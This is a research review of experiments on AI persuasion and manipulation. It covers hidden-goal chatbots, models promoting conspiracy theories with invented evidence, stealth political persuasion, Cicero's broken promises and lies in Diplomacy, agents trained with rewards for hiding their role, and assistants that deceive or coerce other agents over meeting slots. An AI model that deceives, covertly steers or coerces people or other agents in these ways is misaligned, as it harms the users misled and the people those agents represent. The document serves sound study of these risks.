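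GPT-5's result shows that a newer model can plan several steps to create a belief, including a false one, but not that newer models have overcome o3's weakness. The characters went wherever the model sent them, and their beliefs followed from what it let them see. The model didn't have to work out any hidden mental states, so the task is closer to the revealed condition of MindGames. The models' success also varied more between settings than people's did, although the goals were the same. Slater and colleagues say the models may have relied on associations with particular words or on other shortcuts.

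Both models and people produced true beliefs in others more easily than false ones. Producing a false belief is harder because it requires hiding something, so the gap reflects difficulty rather than reluctance, although Slater and colleagues call it a positive sign for alignment. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested.

Developers can also add an explicit model of the target. *ToMAP* (2025) gives a persuader separate components that predict the other side's counterarguments and attitudes. In *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026), the small model Qwen-3-8B used added theory-of-mind reasoning and beat GPT-5, which had ordinary prompts, on most measures. Only six volunteers took part. Five graduate students judged the conversations, so the test did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

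### Does tailoring matter more than quantity?

If language models persuaded mainly by modelling the individual, information about that person would make them much more persuasive. Early evidence suggested that it did. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that AI messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

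A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalisation had only a small effect. Its 76,977 UK participants talked to language models about political issues and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some models received the participant's initial rating and reasons for it, and others were also trained on data about age, gender and politics. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point.

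Instructing a model to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Two strategies that depend on the listener, moral reframing (tying an argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than the basic instruction. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions.

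Personalisation in this study meant giving the model information about the participant in advance. A model without this information could still respond to the participant's replies. The small effect therefore shows that a profile adds little to a conversation, but not that models ignore the person. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, which could be either because the model responded better to the person or because it gave more information.

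*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later tested quantity more directly by limiting AI persuaders to the message length and writing speed of skilled human debaters. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which removed the AI's advantage over the debaters. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by about 7. The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

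Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a long list may make a case look strong, or more claims may raise the chance that one suits the listener. If the third explanation is right, quantity could substitute for theory of mind, because a persuader that can make 37 claims doesn't need to know in advance which one will work.

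A chatbot can make more claims without making more false ones. In the 2025 study, the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy, and AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests this may be because models run out of reliable facts. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on a chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7% of them were above the accuracy threshold.

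MindGames gives little support to the quantity explanation. Once the analysis accounted for who was persuading, the number of facts did not predict success, and longer messages were associated with less success in the role-play games. But the game offers only nine facts, so a persuader soon runs out of true ones.

The quantity of information also seems to explain changes in attitude better than changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. Across 15 experimental conditions, how much participants said they had learned was strongly correlated with changes in their support for the petition (*r* = 0.87), but not with signing (*r* = −0.15). In a second study, giving information about the issue was one of the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes,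 but the worst for getting signatures.

The most effective strategy for getting signatures was to let the model choose among all the other techniques during the conversation. This raised signing by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for the best single technique, helping people plan how they would act. If the difference comes from adapting to the person, adapting adds only 2.5 points.

### A learned map from messages to reactions

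These results suggest a simpler model of a persuasive agent than the nested ones. Let *h* be the conversation so far, *m* a possible reply, and *f*(*h*, *m*) the agent's prediction of how much the reply will change the listener's belief. The agent sends the reply with the highest value of *f*. The rule has no term for what the listener knows or wants, or for what the listener thinks of the agent.

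Hackenburg and colleagues built such a system for the 2025 study. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This increased the persuasiveness of open models by 2.3 points on average, while training them to imitate successful conversations had no significant effect. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less.

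A learned map, unlike a nested model, requires only past conversations and a measure of how people reacted. But it doesn't help in judging whether the target benefited.

An agent without a model of its target's mind cannot deceive under Sarkadi and colleagues' definition, but it can still intend to change a belief under Ward and colleagues' behavioural test. The depth of an agent's mentalising is a poor measure of its influence, since an agent that mentalises shallowly but has good data may persuade more people than one that mentalises deeply from a mistaken model.

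The map describes only what a system does, so the version of GPT-4o that predicted persuasion may still represent listeners' beliefs internally in some form. A simple map of familiar reactions also doesn't easily explain how o3 picked the right facts for a bot with arbitrary values, or how GPT-5 got characters to hold false beliefs about what other characters believed. Both results look more like planning, and each model already had the information it needed.

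A system that relies on a learned map should do badly with someone who reacts unlike the people in its data, while a system that plans should ask questions and adapt. The bot reacted unlike those people, and o3 did badly with it. Moore and colleagues expect human persuaders to have a similar advantage over models like o3 with people who examine arguments carefully, but have not yet tested this.

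## How far do language models move people, and at whose cost?

Researchers can easily measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion by comparing their answers before and after it. Harm is harder to measure because it requires knowing what would have been good for the person. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the change in opinion. A few come closer to measuring harm by using a stand-in for people's interests, such as whether a belief is true or whether the researchers think an option is bad.

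### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

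The human experts had good reasons to try hard. The best of them could win £1,000. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The 19 canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and typically had about 10,000 such conversations behind them. The table gives the shift that each group achieved, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved people:

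| Persuaders | Shift (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

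The AI lost its lead when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the debaters' pace and message length. Without that limit, it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took about 95 seconds. The AI's advantage may therefore depend on a medium where one side can write five times as much as the other. The researchers did not test whether the AI would keep its lead in speech.

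In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or a canvasser and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

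These results show only how far people moved. Someone who moves 13 points towards a policy may have learned something or may have come to believe a falsehood, and someone who gives away 21 pence more may be glad to have done so. Worryingly, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (*r* = 0.05), and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. So we can't assume that only good arguments moved people.

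### Do manipulative tactics work better?

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. They divided participants into three groups:

- One group talked to a model with a covert goal and an instruction to use manipulative tactics.
- Another talked to a model that had the covert goal and an instruction not to deceive or invent misinformation.
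- The third read static cards and talked to no model.

The cards also favoured one side, so the experiment compares a chatbot with something like a slanted leaflet and has no group free from influence.

In the policy task, people discussed an issue such as police use of facial recognition and could then sign a petition or donate part of a bonus. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a bonus on their choice. In the health task, they chose between two supplements and could give up part of a bonus for a trial. Akbulut and colleagues recorded whether people moved further towards a view they already leaned to, whether they switched sides, and whether they agreed to act or to commit money:

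| Domain | Belief strengthened | Belief switched | Agreed to act | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Both chatbots beat cards | Both chatbots beat cards | Both chatbots beat cards | No clear difference |
| Finance | Told to manipulate beat covert goal, which beat cards | Both chatbots beat cards | No clear difference | Both chatbots beat cards |
| Health | Covert goal did worse than cards | Told to manipulate beat both others | No clear difference | No clear difference |

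Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model with only a covert goal. Yet the two versions were about equally successful on policy.

One likely reason is that the measure of success counts every change of mind, however the model produced it. Both versions argued for a side, and even when the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, about 70% of its replies contained none. Ordinary argument could have caused most of the changes of mind in both groups.

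Some tactics may also backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's views, while maligning outsiders and sowing doubt about people's surroundings were correlated with more. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons. The correlations also don't show that the tactics caused the difference, since a model might appeal to guilt because its other arguments have already failed.

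The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or give up money, even though their beliefs strengthened less. A developer who tests a model only on British opinions about policy would learn little about how it affects an Indian user choosing a supplement.

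Akbulut and colleagues use changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm, but these changes are weak evidence of harm. The funds, supplements and charities were all invented, and each choice was a trade-off with no right answer, so someone who moved money into the risky fund may have chosen well or badly. The researchers separately measure how often the model used tactics they consider wrong in themselves.

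A smaller experiment comes closer to measuring damage. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or personal conflicts. Each decision had one option the researchers considered best and three they considered harmful, such as buying more than necessary. Each person talked to a neutral assistant that tried to help them, an assistant with a hidden aim, or an assistant with a hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics.

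In the financial decisions, 61.4% of choices shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with the assistant that had only a hidden aim, 59.6% with the assistant that also had the tactics, and 28.3% with the neutral assistant (35.8% in the paper's abstract). In the personal decisions, the corresponding figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. As in the policy experiments, adding tactics to a hidden aim made little difference.

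By the researchers' standard, these people ended up worse off. The neutral assistant was meant to help people without pushing them towards any option, so the comparison is with a helpful conversation rather than with no conversation. But no participant risked real money, and people may take more care when they do.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied everyday advice in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people who asked questions such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful incentive, such as making the user dependent on it or getting them to spend more. In others it had a hidden incentive to do the user good, or none. People rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

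Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in either direction, but this figure includes people whose assistant had no hidden incentive. A more useful result is that a harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds of someone moving towards the belief it favoured. Even so, moving towards that belief is not necessarily harmful. One of the statements was "AI can provide emotional or mental health support", and a lonely person who comes to agree with it is not obviously worse off.

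Shen and colleagues also tried four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Scores for deceptive or manipulative language were almost unrelated to how far people moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness had a significant correlation, and it was weak (0.14). The researchers then asked language models to predict each person's final rating. The predicted changes correlated moderately with the real ones (between 0.38 and 0.46), but GPT-4o's predictions still missed by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 for guessing that nobody would change their mind. A company could not rely on either approach to tell which conversations had changed a user's mind.

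### Arguing for a falsehood

Moving someone towards a false belief does damage that researchers can check. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

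Every participant had a persuasive conversation, so the results compare each person's belief before and after it, not against a control group. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. These effects did not differ significantly in size. Very large changes toward the truth were more common than very large changes away from it. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

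In the second experiment, GPT-4o with its safeguards in place promoted conspiracy theories about as readily and effectively as the version without safeguards. People also rated the model that misled them as more informative than the one that corrected them.

Corrections worked well after the first experiment. People whose model had argued for the theory learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and addressed the specific claims each person had just heard. Few people who are misled outside an experiment get such a prompt and specific correction.

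In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a theory then raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 for the ordinary model, while arguing against one still lowered belief by 11.0. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, the effect was about 64% as large as before. True statements were enough to raise belief in theories that are mostly false, much as a true description was enough to sell plan A.

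The fourth experiment compared newer models, all with permission to invent evidence:

| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief (points) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Among the three models that usually obeyed, the one with the fewest false claims moved people furthest. So a model can be made to resist this use, but a low rate of false claims does not show that it will. An operator who wants to mislead people can also leave out an instruction to stay accurate.

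These experiments show that people's beliefs became less accurate, which most other experiments do not show. It is less clear whether people were harmed in other ways. In the last experiment, people also wrote mock social media posts. Arguments against a theory made people much less willing to share posts supporting it, while arguments for a theory made little difference.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

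In all the experiments so far, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opening. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 of these people at random into three groups:

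- The stealth group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- The control group used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The open-conversation group also used the unmodified chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

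The results, each compared with people whose chatbot had not tried to persuade them, were:

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. The 95% confidence interval for the stealth effect runs from about zero to 0.069, so there may be practically no effect.

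The chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more. It did so in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject.

However, rarity explains only a small part of the gap. Among the people the instructions did reach, the estimated effect was 0.068, twice the overall figure but less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing mention is probably also a weak argument. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation in the stealth group, compared with 212 in the open conversations. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but their views moved no further.

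Timing probably explains part of the tenfold gap too, given how much the debating AI's effects faded. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, while a stealth conversation might have happened weeks before the final survey. For people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the survey, the estimated effect of actually receiving the argument was 0.14. Velez and colleagues caution against reading this estimate as causal, because it depends on what people chose to discuss.

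Users in the stealth group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it less during the experiment.

Like the debating contest, this experiment measures how far people's views moved. The language model argued against whatever each person already thought, and the results don't show which people moved in the right direction.

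### Do laboratory results overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy. These experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation has begun, but a company can't force its users into one. If the company makes its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, users and outside auditors are more likely to notice. Political conversations are also rare. In one week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. The people who raise politics are also likely to have the firmest views.

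Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, also thinks AI is unlikely to change election results much in the near future, and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose results are among the most alarming, accept part of the argument. They point out that it is hard to hold unpaid people's attention for 14 minutes, and that in mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

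Small effects can in principle add up across many people, but the present evidence is too imprecise to show how much weight to give this point. Suppose a company used the stealth method on a million voters. An effect of 1 percentage point would bring it 10,000 votes, which could decide a close election. But the confidence interval for that estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the company might lose 16,000 votes or gain 37,000. It would be taking a serious legal and commercial risk for a result it could not predict.

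A better reply is that an AI could have a large effect if people spent a lot of time with it, even without superhuman skill. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from several years ago, makes this argument. It agrees that short interactions with untrusted strangers seldom change people in important ways, but argues that persuasion is limited by how much of a person's time the persuader gets. Friends and partners, for example, probably influence people far more than advertisements do. Velez and colleagues' experiment partly tests this, since people used the chatbot for three months, and there was no clear sign that the effect grew from week to week. But their chatbot was an assistant that occasionally mentioned a policy. A companion that someone confides in every evening would have many more chances to influence them, including how they see their own life, whether or not politics came up.

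The field experiment seems to me a poor guide to decisions outside politics. Its chatbot struggled because users rarely brought up the subject, whereas a shopper brings it up unprompted and wants a recommendation. It also matters less if the influence fades, since the shopper may buy within minutes. In the charity experiment, likewise, the AI's influence had disappeared a few months later, but the money had already gone.

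The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues supports this. When they told the persuasive chatbot to hide what it was doing, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, so concealment again made the chatbot less persuasive. That share was still 18 points higher than with the search engine, and only 14.6% of people reported noticing any bias. A warning and clear "Sponsored" labels gave people little protection, since 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly fewer than without them. Simply placing sponsored books first in the chat had little effect, so the effect came from the persuasion rather than the chat format.

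Velez and colleagues list other reasons why a determined company might persuade people more than they did. They deliberately kept their instructions restrained, they did not train the model to persuade, and their participants knew they were in a study. Other features of the design made persuasion easier, such as paying people to have at least ten conversations a week and choosing an issue on which many Americans have no firm opinion. On balance, the field experiment is good evidence that a hidden instruction does not make an ordinary assistant highly persuasive about politics. It is much weaker evidence that hidden instructions would have little effect in a chatbot that helps people shop, invest or cope with loneliness.

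### The missing comparison

The dispute over real-world effects is mostly about movement. Better field experiments could settle it and still leave us ignorant about damage, because few of these studies include any test of what would have been better for the target:

| Study | What the researchers compared the AI with | How they judged whether a change was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A non-political chat and human persuaders | They did not |
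| Akbulut and colleagues | Slanted cards | They did not |
| Sabour and colleagues | A helpful assistant | By options they had labelled harmful |
| Shen and colleagues | Harmless or no hidden incentives | By beliefs they had linked to harmful incentives |
| Costello and colleagues | The same person's earlier belief | By fact-checking |
| Velez and colleagues | An unmodified chatbot | They did not |
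| Salvi and colleagues | A search engine | By whether people kept their book after learning which ones were sponsored |

Only Salvi and colleagues let participants judge for themselves after learning more, and even those participants were far from fully informed. Fact-checking works for conspiracy theories but can't show which of two funds is better for an investor, because that depends on how much risk the investor can tolerate. An option that a researcher labels harmful may be harmful for most people but not for the person choosing.

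For political opinions, *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes deliberative polls as a substitute. In these polls, people discuss an issue with the help of balanced information, and researchers record how their opinions change. If a language model moves people in the same direction, that is some evidence that its influence resembles the effect of learning and thinking more. Shen and colleagues report that models and polls do tend to shift opinions in the same direction. But this compares groups, so a model could move the average user towards the view that informed people reach while moving many individuals away from what they would have concluded themselves. *DeliberationBench* also allows that some influence could be better than deliberative polling, so disagreement with the poll wouldn't prove that a model had done harm.

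The MindGames experiments avoided the problem by designing the game so that it determined what a fully informed player would choose. Researchers can do that when they have assigned the values or can measure them well enough, but most real choices meet neither condition.

Ethics explains part of the gap. No review board should let researchers talk people into ruinous investments, which is why these experiments use invented funds, imaginary money and small bonuses. But researchers can find out what people would choose with full information without hurting anyone. Salvi and colleagues' design would need only one more group of readers, who would get an honest summary and a sample chapter of every book that suits their request, none of them sponsored. If those readers were happier with their books a month later than the readers the chatbot had persuaded, the difference would be a measure of the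 harm.

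## Can artificial agents persuade and manipulate each other?

People have begun to let AI agents shop, bargain and arrange meetings for them, and the other party may use an agent too. Researchers who use language models as stand-ins for human listeners have to consider whether the models react as people would, but this doesn't matter when the real target is an AI agent.

Some things that are hidden in a person are easier to find out in an artificial agent. Its goal may be written in its instructions, such as "buy this phone for at most $500". Anyone who can run copies of the agent can test ten arguments, each on a copy that hasn't been shown the others. Researchers can also replay a negotiation with and without the attempt at influence, so they can measure what the agent would have done without it, which they have to estimate for people.

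The target's interests, however, usually belong to someone outside the conversation. If a shopping agent overpays, the person it acts for loses the money. The agent's written goal only summarizes what that person wants, and the agent may follow it badly.

### Cicero's promises

Research on agents that influence each other began largely with games. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once, and their promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, an agent Meta built for the game. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average.

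Cicero combines a planner with a language model. The planner predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and picks Cicero's own best move. It also picks a move for the player Cicero is talking to, choosing the one that is best for Cicero among those the player is likely to make or would benefit from. The language model then writes a message that fits both moves, in effect asking the player to make the chosen move.

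Meta tried to make Cicero honest by basing each message on the move it was then planning, and its developers called it "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* disputes this with examples from the game transcripts. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, a player asked where Cicero had been during a ten-minute outage, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

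Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, so a promise could match its plan when sent but not a minute later. *AI Deception* argues that a change of plan can't explain the betrayal of England, because Cicero had made its plan with Germany first. Even if the plan did keep changing, England needed a promise that would last until the end of the turn. A control based on planned moves also does nothing to stop lies about other subjects, such as Cicero's lie about a girlfriend.

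These examples don't show how often Cicero misled people. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games that mixed human players with copies of Cicero, and recorded what each player planned before the talks. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that it had not already planned. They also counted messages that promised a move the sender then did not make:

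| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken promise | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke fewer promises than people did, although the counts of broken promises are rough because only about half of those the software flagged were real. Cicero was also less persuasive than people and harder to persuade. It still won 20 of the 24 games, seemingly through strategy rather than talk. In a further 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication gained a player only about 0.2 territories, which could be chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

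Software can also make promises binding. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes Diplomacy agents that negotiate binding contracts. These contracts give the agents the kind of commitment that the prosecutor had in the courtroom example, and one could have protected England.

### Rewarding an agent for hiding its role

Cicero's designers tried to prevent deception, but *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* describes agents whose designers rewarded it. In the main version of the game, four blue soldiers try to rescue a general, and one red soldier tries to find and shoot the general. A green lumberjack's only goal is to cut down trees. Only the red soldier can see the other players' teams.

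Red earns a bonus for actions that make the others less likely to think it is red. For each action, it estimates

ρ = P(action | red) / P(action),

where both probabilities are what red thinks another player would assign. By Bayes' rule, seeing the action multiplies that player's belief that red is red by ρ. The bonus is −log ρ, so it is positive when the action lowers the belief and negative when it raises it.

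Suppose a blue soldier thinks there is a 20% chance that a nearby stranger is red. Red soldiers fire in a certain direction 50% of the time, and others do so 5% of the time. The overall probability of the shot is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, so ρ is 0.5 / 0.14, or about 3.6. Firing would raise the blue soldier's suspicion to 71% and give red a penalty of about 1.3. If red instead takes an action that red soldiers take 10% of the time and others take 20% of the time, suspicion falls to 11% and red earns a bonus of about 0.6.

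This is second-order reasoning, because red considers what blue believes about red. The designers assumed that agents reason no deeper than this, and that the other players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and know how each role behaves. During training, the designers could read the other agents' actual estimates of who was who and use them to correct red's guesses, which nobody can do with human targets.

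The deception made blue players' beliefs less accurate. They gave the true roles an average probability of 0.62, compared with 0.71 against red players trained without the bonus. They would have reached 0.66 by guessing from the number of players on each team alone. But red gained little from this, as its average score rose from −8.7 to −7.2 on a scale where a loss is −10 and a win is 10. Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, even though it had a reason to hide.

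### Two assistants arrange a meeting

Diplomacy and hidden-role games reward players for misleading others. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a more ordinary task, in which two assistants negotiate when their users will meet.

They define three kinds of influence by how each one changes the target's decision:

- Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that make the target prefer the requested action.
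- Deception gives the target false information to reason from.
- Coercion threatens or imposes costs, so that the target complies to avoid them.

Smith and colleagues leave the target's awareness and autonomy out of their scheme because nobody yet knows what these would mean for an AI agent. They count a claim as false only if the facts contradict it, so an agent that misleads by omission, like the sales agent that described only plan A, oddly counts as persuading.

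The two assistants book a meeting by choosing the same slot. Each sees only its own user's calendar, which has eight one-hour slots. The user prefers one slot, finds some others acceptable, and is booked for the rest. Each user is booked during the other's preferred slot, and exactly one slot is acceptable to both. In one pair of calendars, the first user prefers 11:00, the second prefers 13:00, and both would accept 9:00.

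The first assistant, the influencing agent, scored 1 if its user got the preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable slot, and 0 for a slot that clashed or for no meeting. In the baseline, its instructions were to represent its user accurately. In the other conditions, they were to get the preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion. Each condition included about 2,000 negotiations.

Smith and colleagues scored only the first user. The last column of the table applies the same scale to the second user and gives the highest average that the agreed slots allow:

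| Condition | First user's preferred slot | Acceptable to first user | No meeting | First user's score | Second user's score, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3% | 97% | 0% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | 36% | 29% | 35% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Deception | 70% | 17% | 13% | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Coercion | 54% | 2% | 45% | 0.54 | 0.01 |

Deception raised the first user's score by about 0.28 after controlling for which models were paired. Persuasion won the preferred slot far more often than the baseline did, but brought no overall gain. It moved about a third of negotiations from the usual compromise to the preferred slot, which raises the score by 0.5, and about a third to no meeting at all, which lowers it by 0.5. Failed negotiations also offset most of the gains from coercion.

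Whenever the talks failed, the influencing assistant held on to its preferred slot until the end. Its instructions encouraged this by telling it to give way only if the situation really changed. The deceiving assistant had the same instruction, but its lies usually got the other assistant to give in first. The coercing assistant was not allowed to compromise at all, and an error ended its talks after 8 messages instead of 12. Longer talks might have produced more deals, so coercion's score is probably too low.

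The second user lost heavily under all three methods. We can calculate this loss because the calendar lists each slot's value to the user. Persuasion left the first user no better off, so a study that measured only whether the influencing agent gained would have found almost no effect.

### Capability, inclination and the next release

These assistants were instructed to influence each other, so the results show what they can do but not what they are inclined to do. The baseline doesn't show their inclinations either, because although the assistants nearly always compromised there, their instructions also asked for accuracy. The experiment did not test what happens when a user just writes "get me 11:00" without asking for either influence or accuracy. Models also differed in how readily they followed instructions. Across all the settings in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in only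 17 of the 2,221 runs in which it had been told to coerce.

The results also depend on the target. The share of negotiations in which each target gave up the slot that the influencing assistant wanted was:

| Target | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47% | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 84% | 73% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never gave in to persuasion, but lies worked on it more than half the time. It couldn't see the other user's calendar, so it couldn't directly check what it was told. Its firmness also made agreement harder to reach. It offered a compromise in 94% of the persuasion runs, but 62% of those runs ended without a meeting.

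These figures may go out of date when a developer releases a new version of a model, which could be easier or harder to influence. An influencing agent could practise on the new version as soon as it came out. Smith and colleagues also found that agents could influence other agents assigned to review their work. They advise testing agents in conditions close to those of actual use, because the effects varied so much between models and settings.

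### Facing a stronger bargainer

Agents can do damage without being told to deceive or threaten. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), language models negotiated over real products, from electronics to houses. The seller knew the wholesale price, the buyer knew its user's budget, and each had instructions to get the best price.

When a weaker model sold to DeepSeek-R1, it received on average 9.5% less than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to itself, and when it bought from DeepSeek-R1, it paid between 1% and 2% more. These percentages come from average payments of over a million dollars, so they mostly reflect the most expensive items and may not hold for cheaper ones such as headphones.

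Some sellers simply asked buyers for their budget, which required no subtle model of the buyer's mind. Many buyers revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Some sellers then aimed for that figure even when it was above the listed price, and the buyers accepted. Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less hard, although all buyers were told to get the lowest price they could. The buyers' written goal was therefore a poor predictor of their behavior, and writing down the budget gave sellers something to exploit.

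Zhu and colleagues simulated the users, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and carried out the deals from one run. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent.

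For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after adjusting for sellers' asking prices.

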